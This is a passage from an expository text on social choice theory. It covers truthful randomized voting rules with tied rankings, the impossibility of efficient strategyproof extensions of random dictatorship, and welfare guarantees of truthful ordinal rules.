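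Gibbard showed that his theorem does not extend to rankings that allow ties. His counterexample is serial dictatorship, in which voter 2 chooses among voter 1's favourites, and so on. This rule is truthful, but with three or more candidates it is not a mixture of one-voter and two-candidate rules.

1. Serial dictatorship uses no chance, so it can only be a mixture of copies of itself.
2. It is not a one-voter rule. If voter 1 has the ranking {*a*, *b*}, *c*, voter 2's ballot decides between *a* and *b*, but voter 1's ballot determines whether voter 2 has that choice.
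3. It is not a two-candidate rule, because any candidate wins if voter 1 ranks it alone in first place.

The proof for strict rankings fails with ties at the step that separates the effects of different ballots. Suppose voter 2 moves *a* above *b*. This changes the winner from *b* to *a* if voter 1's ballot is {*a*, *b*}, *c*, but *c* wins either way if voter 1's ballot is *c*, {*a*, *b*}. Voter 1 ties *a* and *b* on both ballots, so the effect of voter 2's swap depends on where voter 1 places *c*. When *a* and *b* are tied, *c* can pass both at once, whereas on strict ballots it would have to pass them one at a time, and each step would leave the probability of one of them unchanged.

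Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen remark in a footnote that the description of truthful rules would be "much more complicated" with ties. They do not elaborate, but serial dictatorship suggests why. When voter 1 leaves several candidates tied, the other voters can use any truthful rule to choose among them, and a different one for each set of tied candidates. They might use majority vote between *a* and *b*, a coin toss between *b* and *c*, and random serial dictatorship for all three. Nobody gains by lying, for the same reason as when a majority settles a dictator's tie. The resulting rule can depend on every ballot and elect any candidate.

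### What the theorem still implies when voters have ties

Gibbard's theorem still applies to elections where nobody reports a tie. In those elections, any truthful rule for weak rankings must give the same lotteries as some mixture of one-voter and two-candidate rules. For example, serial dictatorship gives the same results as a dictatorship by voter 1.

Gibbard considers such mixtures "grossly defective" for making community decisions. He argues that allowing ties does not make a truthful rule acceptable, because the rule still chooses in an unacceptable way whenever all ballots are strict. This is a reasonable objection to a rule meant for all elections, but it is weaker where strict ballots never occur, as with the flatmates who care only about their own rooms.

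One of Gibbard's corollaries still holds when voters may be indifferent. If there are at least three candidates and a truthful rule always chooses a lottery such that no other lottery would give every voter a higher expected value, the rule must be a dictatorship. Random dictatorship fails this condition on strict rankings. Suppose voter 1 values *a* at 1, *b* at 0.9 and *c* at 0, while voters 2 and 3 value *c* at 1, *b* at 0.9 and *a* at 0. Random dictatorship gives voter 1 an expected value of 1/3 and the others 2/3, but all three would get 0.9 if *b* won for certain.

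### Why breaking ties by name does not repair the description

Breaking ties by name, as Lee does, makes the top-*q* and threshold-*q* rules lose neutrality on weak rankings in different ways.

Suppose every voter ranks *a* and *b* equally, above *c*, so that a neutral rule must give *a* and *b* equal chances. Breaking ties by name turns every ballot into *a*, *b*, *c*, so random dictatorship always elects *a*. Under a threshold rule with a reachable threshold, *a* beats both rivals and *b* beats only *c*, so *a* wins with probability 2/3 and *b* with probability 1/3. The top-2 rule treats *a* and *b* equally here, but if every voter ranks *a* first and *b* and *c* equally below it, the rule elects *b* half the time and never elects *c*. Only the rule that ignores the ballots stays neutral.

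Drawing the name order at random restores neutrality, but Barberà's weights still do not fully describe a rule on rankings with ties. Random dictatorship with a random name order and random serial dictatorship are both truthful, anonymous and neutral, and both have the rank weights 1, 0, 0 on strict ballots. But if voter 1 ranks the candidates {*a*, *b*}, *c* and voter 2 ranks them *b*, *a*, *c*, random dictatorship with a random name order elects *a* with probability 1/4, while random serial dictatorship always elects *b*.

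### Truthful rules that use numerical values

Gibbard's theorem covers only ordinal rules, but some truthful rules also use the strength of voters' preferences. For example, with three candidates, a rule could draw a voter and give that voter the better of two lotteries:

- the favourite wins with probability 2/3 and each of the others with probability 1/6;
- the first and second choices each win with probability 1/2.

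If the voter values the candidates at 1, *v* and 0, the first lottery is worth 2/3 + *v*/6 and the second 1/2 + *v*/2. The rule picks the second when the reported *v* is above 1/2. An honest report gets the voter the better lottery, so lying cannot help. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen use a smoother rule, the quadratic lottery designed by Uriel Feige and Moshe Tennenholtz, in which each candidate's chance of winning is a quadratic function of *v*.

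Dutta and colleagues explain why cardinal rules are harder to describe. Under a truthful ordinal rule, swapping two adjacent candidates in a ranking affects only their chances, whereas under a cardinal rule, changing one candidate's value can affect every candidate's chances. In the example, raising *v* from 0.4 to 0.6 leaves the ranking the same but lowers the favourite's chance from 2/3 to 1/2, raises the second choice's from 1/6 to 1/2, and lowers the last choice's from 1/6 to 0.

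The best-known result is an unpublished theorem that Aanund Hylland proved in 1980. It assumes that there are at least three candidates, that every voter has a single favourite, and that a candidate who is everyone's favourite wins for certain. Under these assumptions, the only truthful cardinal rules draw a voter with fixed probabilities, which may differ between voters, and elect that voter's favourite. These rules do not use the numerical values. Ties below first place do not affect the result. Brandl and colleagues report that if voters may also tie candidates for first place, the only reasonable truthful rules draw a voter in the same way and elect one of that voter's favourites.

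Dutta and colleagues offered a simpler proof of Hylland's theorem, but John Hegeman found a mistake in it. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2008) acknowledged in a correction, also titled *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes*, that one step exchanges two limits without justification. They could repair the proof only with an extra assumption, for example that a candidate whom every voter likes least never wins. The mistake does not affect Hylland's own proof.

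Another approach replaces the condition on unanimous favourites with one on continuity. Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016), in *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*, show that for strict rankings, a truthful rule must be ordinal if its lottery is uniformly continuous in a voter's values within each ranking. This condition is strong because it applies to values that are not scaled from 0 to 1. When all of a voter's values are close to 0, a tiny change can greatly alter their proportions. For this reason, the quadratic lottery fails the condition even though it varies smoothly with *v*.

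Neither result covers all truthful cardinal rules. Gibbard proved a theorem similar to his 1977 one for procedures with finitely many possible ballots per voter, but a voter who reports numerical values has infinitely many. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen called the general characterisation an open problem. It appears to be still open, since the results on cardinal rules that Lederer (2025) cites in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, like Hylland's and that of Ehlers and colleagues, rely on further conditions.

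## Extending random dictatorship to ballots with ties

Gibbard showed that, on strict rankings, random dictatorship is the only truthful rule that treats all voters alike and never elects a Pareto-dominated candidate. The rule elects the favourite of a randomly drawn voter, so it is incomplete when that voter has several favourites. One way to complete it, random serial dictatorship, keeps all of these properties but can produce a lottery when every voter would prefer another. With at least four voters and four candidates, every rule that treats voters alike and candidates alike either can produce such a lottery or gives some voter a reason to lie.

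### Three ways to choose among the drawn voter's favourites

Suppose voter 1 ranks the candidates {*a*, *b*}, *c* and voter 2 ranks them *b*, *a*, *c*. If the rule draws voter 2, *b* wins. If it draws voter 1, it can choose between *a* and *b* in three ways.

- The name order can decide, which elects *a*.
- A fair draw can decide, so each of the two wins with probability 1/2.
- The remaining voters can decide in random order, as in random serial dictatorship. Voter 2 then picks *b*.

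| Who or what breaks the tie | Chance of *a* | Chance of *b* | Truthful | Anonymous | Neutral | Never elects a dominated candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name order | 1/2 | 1/2 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fair draw | 1/4 | 3/4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Further voters | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Candidate *b* dominates *a* here, because voter 1 likes them equally and voter 2 prefers *b*. Any rule that gives *a* any chance of winning therefore sometimes elects a dominated candidate.

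The first two rules are truthful because breaking ties within ballots by candidate name, in a fixed or random order, preserves truthfulness. Random serial dictatorship is also truthful because it is a mixture of serial dictatorships, each of which is truthful.

If several candidates are left at the end of random serial dictatorship, every voter is indifferent among them. *Theory Random_Serial_Dictatorship*, a computer-checked theory file in the Archive of Formal Proofs, uses this fact to prove that the rule is truthful and never elects a dominated candidate. Choosing among the remaining candidates by a fair draw keeps the rule neutral. Choosing by name order would make it non-neutral, but no voter would be worse off.

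### Efficiency for lotteries

A lottery can be wasteful even if it never elects a dominated candidate. A lottery is SD-efficient if no other lottery is at least as good for every voter and better for at least one, when voters compare lotteries by stochastic dominance (SD). If a lottery is not SD-efficient, the voters could agree to replace it under any valuations consistent with their rankings.

The test is weaker than the one in Gibbard's corollary about expected values. In the corollary's example, all three voters preferred getting *b* for certain to the random dictatorship lottery, but only because each valued *b* at 0.9. If each had valued *b* at 0.2, they would have preferred the lottery. The lottery is SD-efficient because the comparison depends on these valuations.

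Random dictatorship always passes the test when every voter has a single favourite. If no voter finds a lottery worse than random dictatorship, that lottery must give each voter's favourite at least the same chance of winning. Only voters' favourites can win under random dictatorship, so no candidate's chance can fall. The chances already add up to 1, so none can rise either, and the two lotteries must be the same.

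This argument no longer works when voters can tie candidates for first place. A voter who likes *a* and *c* best cares only about their combined chance of winning, so probability can move from one to the other without that voter objecting.

### An election in which everyone wants a different lottery

Brandl and colleagues illustrate the problem with four voters who have the following rankings.

- Voter 1: {*a*, *c*}, *b*, *d*
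- Voter 2: {*b*, *d*}, *a*, *c*
- Voter 3: *a*, *d*, *b*, *c*
- Voter 4: *b*, *c*, *a*, *d*

No candidate dominates another. Under random serial dictatorship, *a* wins if voter 3 comes first, and *b* wins if voter 4 does. If voter 1 comes first, *a* and *c* remain. Voters 2 and 3 would then choose *a*, and voter 4 would choose *c*, so *a* wins with probability 2/3 and *c* with probability 1/3. Similarly, if voter 2 comes first, *b* wins with probability 2/3 and *d* with probability 1/3.

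The total chance of *a* is therefore 1/4 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 5/12. Candidate *b* has the same chance, and *c* and *d* have 1/12 each. Every voter would prefer an even chance of *a* or *b*. The table shows this by listing, for each ranking, the chance that the winner comes from each upper part of it.

| Voter | Upper parts | Random serial dictatorship | Even chance of *a* or *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {*a*, *c*}; {*a*, *b*, *c*} | 1/2; 11/12 | 1/2; 1 |
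| 2 | {*b*, *d*}; {*a*, *b*, *d*} | 1/2; 11/12 | 1/2; 1 |
| 3 | {*a*}; {*a*, *d*}; {*a*, *b*, *d*} | 5/12; 1/2; 11/12 | 1/2; 1/2; 1 |
| 4 | {*b*}; {*b*, *c*}; {*a*, *b*, *c*} | 5/12; 1/2; 11/12 | 1/2; 1/2; 1 |

The loss comes from tie-breaks that are each reasonable on their own. Voter 4 turns voter 1's tie into a win for *c*, and voter 3 turns voter 2's tie into a win for *d*. Voters 3 and 4 each gain from their own choice but lose more from the other's. All four voters prefer an even draw between *a* and *b* to an even draw between *c* and *d*, so any lottery that gives both *c* and *d* a chance is wasteful here.

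With the name order *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, voter 1's ballot counts for *a* and voter 2's for *b*. The rule then picks *a* or *b* with equal probability, which is the lottery everyone prefers. This lottery is SD-efficient because *a* is voter 3's sole favourite and *b* is voter 4's. With the reverse order, the two tied ballots count for *c* and *d*, and each of the four candidates wins with probability 1/4.

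| Tie-break | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name order *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Further voters | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Fair draw | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Name order *d*, *c*, *b*, *a* | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Every voter prefers each lottery in the table to the ones below it. A name order can therefore do better than random serial dictatorship, but only if the candidates happen to have favorable names. The order must be fixed before anyone votes, and the one that does best here would do worst if *a* swapped names with *c*, and *b* with *d*.

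A majority vote also repairs this election, though it does not work in every election. When the drawn voter has exactly two favourites, the other voters choose between them by majority, with a coin toss if they are evenly split. Otherwise, the rule follows random serial dictatorship. It is truthful for the same reason as the majority vote that settles a dictator's tie. It is also anonymous and neutral, and never elects a dominated candidate. In this election, the other voters break voter 1's tie in favour of *a* and voter 2's in favour of *b*, both by two votes to one, so *a* and *b* each win with probability 1/2.

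### Why no extension of random dictatorship is efficient

Brandl and colleagues proved that no extension of random dictatorship to ballots that allow ties is anonymous, neutral, SD-efficient and truthful when there are at least four voters and four candidates. An extension is any rule that agrees with random dictatorship whenever every voter has a single favourite. The theorem holds even under the lenient standard of truthfulness, which forbids only lies that help under every valuation, so it also rules out extensions that meet Gibbard's stricter standard.

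The proof changes one ballot at a time and works out what the rule must do.

1. Start with the ballots {*a*, *c*}, {*b*, *d*}; {*b*, *d*}, {*a*, *c*}; {*a*, *d*}, *b*, *c*; and {*b*, *c*}, *a*, *d*. Exchanging *a* with *b* and *c* with *d* produces the same four ballots in different hands. So *a* and *b* must have equal chances, and so must *c* and *d*. No voter finds an even draw between *a* and *b* worse than one between *c* and *d*, and voters 3 and 4 find it better. An efficient rule must therefore elect *a* or *b* with probability 1/2 each.
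2. Change voter 3's ballot to *a*, *d*, {*b*, *c*}. The result must stay the same.
3. Change voter 2's ballot to *b*, {*a*, *c*}, *d*. Now *a* dominates *d*, so *d* has no chance. The chance of *b* must stay at 1/2. If it rose, a voter with the old ranking could gain by submitting the new ballot, and if it fell, a voter with the new ranking could gain by submitting the old one.
4. Change voter 1's ballot to *c*, *a*, {*b*, *d*}. The chance of *b* cannot fall below 1/2, or a voter who truly had the ranking {*a*, *c*}, {*b*, *d*} would gain by submitting this ballot.
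5. Change voter 1's ballot again, to *c*, {*a*, *b*}, *d*. Exchanging *b* and *c* now produces the same ballots, so these two have equal chances, of at most 1/2 each. Voter 1 must not be able to gain by switching between this ballot and the previous one. That keeps the chance of *c* unchanged and prevents the chance of *a* from rising, so the chance of *b* is still at least 1/2. Hence *b* and *c* win with probability 1/2 each.
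6. Change voter 4's ballot from {*b*, *c*}, *a*, *d* to *b*, *c*, *a*, *d*. All four voters now have single favourites, so the rule must follow random dictatorship and elect *b* with probability 1/2 and *a* and *c* with probability 1/4 each. But voter 4 can get the lottery from step 5 by pretending to tie *b* and *c*. The chance of *b* stays the same, and the chance that *b* or *c* wins rises from 3/4 to 1. The rule is not truthful.

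Step 2 is the hardest to prove, and its proof uses seven other elections. Part of the proof shows that *a* cannot win with probability above 1/2 in one of these elections. If it did, the voters could change their ballots one by one until two of them ranked *a* first and all other candidates tied below, and the other two did the same for *b*. Truthfulness and efficiency would keep *a*'s chance of winning above 1/2 after each change, which is impossible because the final ballots treat *a* and *b* identically.

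The majority repair also fails in the election from step 1. Voter 2 is indifferent between *a* and *c*, and voters 3 and 4 disagree, so a coin toss settles voter 1's tie. The same happens with voter 2's tie. The resulting probabilities are 3/8 each for *a* and *b* and 1/8 each for *c* and *d*, which is not efficient.

The proof for larger elections has a gap. Brandl and colleagues add voters who are indifferent among all candidates. These voters have no single favourite, so step 6 can no longer rely on the assumption that the rule agrees with random dictatorship. A stronger theorem closes the gap without making that assumption.

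### The general theorem and its computer proof

*Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2016) showed that with at least four voters and four candidates, no anonymous and neutral rule for weak rankings is both SD-efficient and truthful, even by the lenient standard. This holds whether or not the rule resembles random dictatorship on strict rankings.

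They found the proof with an SMT solver, which works like a SAT solver but can also handle equations and inequalities. This suits lotteries, because the solver can treat each candidate's chance of winning each election as an unknown number.

Efficiency can be expressed in this form, even though it compares a lottery with infinitely many others, because whether a lottery is SD-efficient depends only on which candidates have a positive chance. If the voters would accept a shift of probability away from certain candidates, they would accept a small shift of the same kind from any lottery that gives all those candidates a chance. The researchers could therefore list the wasteful combinations of candidates in each election, such as *c* and *d* above, and require at least one member of each combination to have no chance.

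Four voters can rank four candidates in 31,640,625 ways. Counting elections that differ only in the names of voters and candidates as one leaves 60,865, which was still too many for the solver. The researchers instead started from the election in step 1 above and included only elections that could be reached from it by a sequence of four small changes. Each change created or broke one tie or, in some steps, swapped two neighbouring candidates. The solver could still satisfy all the conditions when the sequence was shorter, but with four changes it showed within minutes that they were contradictory. Just 94 constraints on 47 elections were enough to produce the contradiction.

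Three other solvers confirmed that these constraints are contradictory. The researchers checked the program's statement of the problem by using the program to reproduce several known theorems. They then turned the constraints into a proof of about 400 lines that Isabelle verified in full, including the definitions and the step to larger elections.

Brandt and Lederer give a proof of less than two pages that uses 13 elections, so people can now also check the theorem without a computer. In its central election, voters 1 to 4 report, in order, {*b*, *c*}, *d*, *a*; *d*, {*a*, *b*}, *c*; *b*, *a*, {*c*, *d*}; and *c*, *d*, {*a*, *b*}. Brandt and Lederer use one set of symmetric elections to show that only *b* or *c* can win, and another to show that *b* must win for certain. *b* must still win for certain if voter 3 switches to {*a*, *b*}, {*c*, *d*} and voter 4 to {*c*, *d*}, {*a*, *b*}. But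 voter 2, who likes *d* best and *b* second best, could then report {*a*, *d*}, *b*, *c*. This produces another symmetric election, in which *b* and *d* must each win with probability 1/2, so voter 2 gains.

The theorem's minimum size cannot be reduced, because random serial dictatorship meets all the conditions with up to three candidates, or with up to three voters and five candidates.

### Which conditions the theorem needs

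Random serial dictatorship fails only SD-efficiency. Serial dictatorship fails only anonymity, provided that a fair draw decides among any candidates left at the end.

Maximal lotteries fail only truthfulness. A lottery is maximal if, for every rival candidate, at least as many voters on average prefer the lottery's pick to the rival as prefer the rival to the pick. If the winning player in the game that defines the essential set scores the margin of victory instead of one point, the equilibrium probabilities form a maximal lottery. If there is a Condorcet winner, that candidate wins for certain.

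Maximal lotteries are SD-efficient. To see why, suppose every voter found lottery *q* at least as good as *p*, and one found it better. If we drew a candidate from each lottery, each voter would prefer *q*'s candidate at least as often as *p*'s, and one voter would do so more often. On average, more voters would then prefer *q*'s candidate to *p*'s than the reverse, so *p* would not be maximal.

A voter can manipulate the rule in the following five-voter election. Voter 1 ranks *a* and *b* tied above *c*, voter 2 ranks the candidates *a*, *b*, *c*, voter 3 ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*, and voters 4 and 5 rank them *c*, *a*, *b*. Then *a* beats *b* by two votes, *b* beats *c* by one, and *c* beats *a* by one. The maximal lottery elects *c* with probability 1/2 and *a* and *b* with probability 1/4 each. If voter 1 instead reports *b*, *a*, *c*, the margin of *a* over *b* shrinks to one vote and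 each candidate wins with probability 1/3. The lie raises the probability that *a* or *b* wins from 1/2 to 2/3, so voter 1 benefits under every valuation consistent with their true ranking.

It appears to be still unknown whether the theorem needs neutrality. Brandl and colleagues left the question open, although their proof uses only a weakened form of neutrality, and Brandt and Lederer's newer proof still assumes it. The answer matters for breaking ties by name, which violates neutrality. Completing ballots by name and then applying random dictatorship does not settle the question, because the resulting rule can elect dominated candidates and so fails efficiency as well. Another rule that uses names might still be truthful, anonymous and SD-efficient.

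An even-chance rule picks a set of candidates and gives each member the same chance of winning. Brandt and Lederer prove that, with at least three voters and three candidates, if such a rule accepts weak rankings, never elects a dominated candidate and is truthful by the lenient standard, then it must always choose from the favourites of one or two fixed voters. It therefore cannot be anonymous, whether or not it is neutral.

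### Rules that use numerical values

Letting voters report numerical values does not avoid the problem. We can turn any cardinal rule into an ordinal one by choosing a valuation for each possible ranking and feeding those valuations into the rule. Brandl and colleagues point out that if the cardinal rule were anonymous, neutral, truthful and efficient in terms of expected value, the ordinal rule would meet all the conditions of their impossibility theorem. So no such cardinal rule exists when there are at least four voters and four candidates.

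When voters may tie candidates for first place, the results of Hylland and Nandeibam imply that every truthful cardinal rule that respects unanimity is a weak random dictatorship. Such a rule draws a voter with fixed probabilities and elects one of that voter's favourites. The three extensions at the start of this section and the version with a majority vote all have this form, with equal probabilities for all voters.

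The description doesn't specify how the rule chooses among the favourites, and some ways of choosing make it manipulable. For example, suppose the rule always draws voter 1 and, if voter 1 has two favourites, elects the one that voter 2 ranks lower. This is a weak random dictatorship, but voter 2 can get the one they prefer elected by falsely ranking it below the other.

Dutta and colleagues examined how far Hylland's theorem about single favourites relies on voters who are almost indifferent. They assumed that if a voter prefers one candidate to another, the voter's values for the two differ by at least some minimum, so exact ties below first place are possible but near-ties are not. They gave an example in which random dictatorship is then not the only truthful rule that respects unanimity. They also argued that as the minimum shrinks towards zero, any sequence of such rules must approach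 random dictatorship wherever it converges.

### Is random serial dictatorship the only rule of its kind?

In voting generally, random serial dictatorship and its version with a majority vote are both truthful, anonymous and neutral, and neither ever elects a dominated candidate. The two can differ once there are four voters, so random serial dictatorship is not the only rule with these properties.

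The question is harder when the candidates are ways of assigning objects, such as the flatmates' rooms. Random serial dictatorship then lets the flatmates pick rooms in random order. Economists long wondered whether any other truthful rule gives people with identical preferences identical chances and never chooses a dominated assignment. Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin showed in 2001 that no other truthful rule does for three people and three objects, as in the flatmates' case.

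In *Towards a Characterization of Random Serial Dictatorship*, Brandt, Greger and Romen (2023) turned weakened forms of the conditions into linear equations. If the equations for a given number of people have only one solution, random serial dictatorship is the only rule that meets the conditions. The number of unknowns grows quickly, from 1,944 for three people and three objects to more than five million for four of each. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported a computer proof of uniqueness for up to five people, but they later withdrew the proof because they doubted their program.

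Basteck and Ehlers (2025), in *On (constrained) efficiency of strategy-proof random assignment*, confirmed these doubts by constructing other rules that meet all three conditions whenever there are at least five people and five objects. Ben Zaquen and Holzman (2026), in *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness*, settled the remaining cases. Random serial dictatorship is the only rule that meets the conditions when there are at most three people, whatever the number of objects, or exactly four people and four objects. In all other cases, such as four flatmates choosing among five rooms, other rules meet them too.

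To build the alternatives, Ben Zaquen and Holzman start with a deterministic rule that gives each person a different role. Assigning the roles at random turns this rule into random serial dictatorship. They then change the deterministic rule's results for a few chosen sets of preferences, keeping it truthful and efficient, and assign the roles at random again. The new rule treats people with identical preferences equally, but some outcomes have different probabilities than under random serial dictatorship.

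A stronger condition than truthfulness restores uniqueness for any number of people and objects. *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule* (Basteck, 2025) requires that the chance of an assignment not fall when preferences change so that nobody ranks their object in that assignment lower than before. For voters who rank all candidates without ties, this condition is equivalent to truthfulness, so Basteck's theorem mirrors Gibbard's result on random dictatorship. In assignment problems, the condition is stronger because everyone is indifferent between assignments that give them the same object. Under a truthful rule, one person's ballot can then affect what others receive without affecting that person's own chances.

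### Weaker forms of truthfulness

When rankings are strict, the lenient standard allows much more decisive rules. Brandt and Lederer show, for example, that a rule can meet it while making each candidate's chance of winning proportional to the square of its number of first places. If 900 of 1,000 voters put *a* first and the rest put *b* first, *a* wins with probability about 98.8%, compared with 90% under random dictatorship. The rule is anonymous and neutral and never elects a dominated candidate.

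Breaking ballot ties by candidate name makes this rule manipulable even by the lenient standard, as it does the omninomination rule. If voter 1 ranks *a* and *b* tied above *c*, voter 2 puts *b* first and voter 3 puts *c* first, then voter 1 can raise the chance of getting a favourite from 2/3 to 4/5 by putting *b* alone in first place. Brandt and Lederer leave open whether a rule for weak rankings must choose only among voters' favourites if it meets the lenient standard and never elects a dominated candidate.

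Lederer weakens truthfulness in another way, requiring honesty to be best only for voters with certain valuations. One of his rules elects a candidate if all but at most *k* voters rank that candidate first, and otherwise follows random dictatorship. When rankings are strict and values are scaled from 0 to 1, voters who value their second choice at no more than 1/(*k* + 1) have no reason to lie under this rule.

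For example, with five voters and *k* = 1, four first places guarantee a win. Suppose one voter ranks the candidates *c*, *b*, *a*, three others rank *b* first and the last ranks *a* first. Honest voting elects *c* with probability 1/5, *b* with probability 3/5 and *a* with probability 1/5, but the first voter can make *b* win for certain by ranking it first. If this voter values *c* at 1, *b* at *v* and *a* at 0, the expected utility is 1/5 + 3*v*/5 from voting honestly and *v* from lying, so honesty is at least as good when *v* is no more than 1/2.

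Lederer also shows that this kind of improvement is impossible if voters may be nearly indifferent between their top two candidates. In that case, no rule that is truthful for them and avoids dominated candidates can guarantee a candidate much more than its share of first places, which is what random dictatorship gives it. His results assume strict rankings, and a tie for first place would violate the condition on values. A voter with such a tie values the second candidate at 1, above the limit for every *k* of at least 1. If the first voter in the example likes *b* and *c* equally and the name order puts *c* before *b*, completing the honest ballot ranks *c* first, and the voter gains by claiming to prefer *b*.

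## How much welfare a truthful rule can guarantee

When there are many candidates, a truthful rule that uses only rankings can guarantee only a small share of the best possible total value. With *m* candidates, the best guarantee stays between two fixed multiples of *m*^(−2/3) as *m* grows. With three candidates and many voters, the best guarantee from rankings alone is between 0.616 and 0.641. Truthful rules that also use numerical values can do better in this case, but how well they can do with many candidates is unknown.

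### The benchmark and three simple rules

Range voting would have a welfare ratio of 1 if voters reported their values honestly, but the opening election showed that they may have reason not to. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen therefore use range voting with honest scores as a benchmark and ask how close a truthful rule can come to it.

With two candidates, majority vote is truthful and matches the benchmark, because every voter values one candidate at 1 and the other at 0. With three or more, truthful rules that don't use randomness guarantee very little welfare. Under a dictatorship, the dictator's favourite wins, even if all the other voters value that candidate near 0. The dictator may barely prefer this winner to a candidate whom everyone values near 1, so with *n* voters the winner may have only about 1/*n* of the best total. If a rule allows only two candidates to win, every voter may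 value both near 0.

Three simple rules that use chance have guarantees that do not vanish as the electorate grows.

- A uniformly random candidate has a ratio of 1/*m*. The worst case occurs when everyone values the same candidate at 1 and the rest near 0.
- Random dictatorship also has a ratio of order 1/*m*. Suppose everyone ranks *x* second, with a value near 1, and the first places are spread evenly over the other *m* − 1 candidates. Then *x* never wins, and each possible winner has about 1/(*m* − 1) of *x*'s total.
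- A majority vote between two random candidates has a ratio of order 1/*m*², which is worse than ignoring the ballots.

The majority vote fails when support is split. Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* are each the favourite of a third of the voters. Every voter values all candidates but their favourite near 0 and ranks the other two of these three last. Each of the three then loses by two to one to every other candidate, so one of them wins only if the rule draws two of them, which happens with probability 6/(*m*(*m* − 1)). With 30 candidates, that is 0.7%, compared with the 3.3% that picking a candidate at random guarantees.

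### Why the worst cases have values close to 0 or 1

For ordinal rules, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen show that it is enough to study elections in which every value is close to 0 or 1. An ordinal rule's lottery depends only on the rankings, so it stays the same when a block of one voter's neighbouring values moves up or down together without changing their order. The rule's expected total and the best candidate's total both change linearly as the block moves, so the rule's share, which is the first total divided by the second, only rises, only falls or stays constant. Moving the block in at least one direction therefore does not raise the share. The block can move that way until it joins the next value, and repeating this leaves every value just above 0 or just below 1. If another candidate becomes the best along the way, the true share is even lower than this calculation gives.

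This is how random dictatorship's share fell towards 2/3 in the opening election.

A similar result holds if each voter's values must add up to 1. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) proves that the worst case then occurs when each voter values some number of top candidates equally and the other candidates at 0.

A strict ranking does not show these near-ties. A voter who finds *a* and *b* almost equally good and a voter who finds *b* and *c* almost equally bad can both submit the ballot *a*, *b*, *c*, and an ordinal rule has to treat them alike.

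Suppose half the voters rank the candidates *a*, *b*, *c* and the other half *c*, *b*, *a*, and an ordinal rule elects *b* with probability *p*. If everyone values *b* near 1, *b* has twice the total of either rival, and the rule's share of the maximum welfare is *p* + (1 − *p*)/2. If everyone values *b* near 0, the share is 1 − *p*. The smaller of these shares is largest when *p* = 1/3, where both equal 2/3. So no ordinal rule for three candidates, truthful or not, can guarantee more than 2/3 when the number of voters is even.

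### A bad election for truthful ordinal rules

With more candidates, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen make the best candidate, *x*, hard to identify by placing it just behind other candidates whom the same voters like almost equally. Their election with 30 candidates has 38 voters.

- Each of 29 voters has a different one of the other candidates as their only favourite, values everyone else near 0 and ranks *x* last.
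- Each of the remaining nine voters values three candidates near 1 and ranks *x* fourth, also with a value near 1. No two of these voters share any of their top three.

The total for *x* is about 9, and no other candidate has more than about 2. If *x* does not win, the share is therefore at most 2/9.

Randomly renaming the voters and candidates before applying a rule cannot lower its ratio, so by Gibbard's theorem we need to consider only mixtures of top-*q* and threshold-*q* rules. The top-4 rule, for example, draws one of the nine voters with probability 9/38 and then elects *x* with probability 1/4, since *x* is among that voter's four favourites.

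| Rule | Chance that *x* wins | Share of the best total, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | 22.2% |
| Top 4 | 5.9% | 26.8% |
| Top 5 | 4.7% | 25.9% |
| Top 10 | 2.4% | 24.1% |
| Top 29 | 0.8% | 22.9% |
| Top 30 (random candidate) | 3.3% | 24.8% |

Threshold rules do no better, because *x* loses every head-to-head vote by at least 29 to 9. It can win only by a coin toss, so its overall chance of winning is at most 1/30. Therefore, with 30 candidates and 38 voters, no truthful ordinal rule can guarantee more than about 27% of the best total welfare.

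For general *m*, let *g* voters each rank *x* below their own group of *k* candidates, with no overlap between groups. The total welfare for *x* is about *g*, so if *x* loses, the share is at most about 2/*g*. A top-*q* rule with *q* below *m* elects *x* with probability at most about *g*/(*mk*). Increasing *k* lowers this probability but also requires a smaller *g*, because *gk* must stay below *m*. Both limits are of order *m*^(−2/3) if *k* is about *m*^(1/3) and *g* is about *m*^(2/3). Adding them gives an upper bound of 5*m*^(−2/3) for at least 20 candidates. Copying every voter the same number of times extends the result to larger electorates, where a few leftover voters make almost no difference.

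The bound also covers rules that draw one ballot at random and use the numerical values on it. If such a rule treats candidates alike and elects the fourth-ranked candidate with probability above 1/4, then at least one of the top three has a probability below 1/4. The voter could gain by swapping those two candidates' values on the ballot.

### A rule that beats a random candidate

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen also construct a truthful ordinal rule with a ratio of at least 0.37*m*^(−3/4). It elects a random candidate with probability 3/4 and uses the top-*q* rule with probability 1/4, where *q* is √*m* rounded down.

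Their proof assumes values near 0 or 1 and treats three cases. Again, *x* is the best candidate and *n* the number of voters.

1. Suppose *x*'s total is at most 2*n*/*m*^(1/4). Every voter values someone at 1, so a random candidate has an average total of at least *n*/*m*. The random candidate alone then secures a share of at least (3/8)*m*^(−3/4).
2. Suppose voters value, on average, at least *m*^(1/4)/2 candidates near 1. A random candidate's average total is correspondingly higher, and *x*'s total is at most *n*, so the random candidate again secures (3/8)*m*^(−3/4).
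3. Otherwise, more than a fraction 2*m*^(−1/4) of the voters value *x* near 1, apart from a negligible error. Each of them either has *x* among their √*m* favourites or values more than √*m* candidates near 1. Voters who value that many candidates make up only about a fraction *m*^(−1/4)/2 of the electorate, because case 2 does not apply. At least a fraction 1.48*m*^(−1/4) therefore have *x* among their favourites. The draw from a voter's favourites elects *x* with probability at least 1.48*m*^(−3/4), and the rule makes that draw a quarter of the time.

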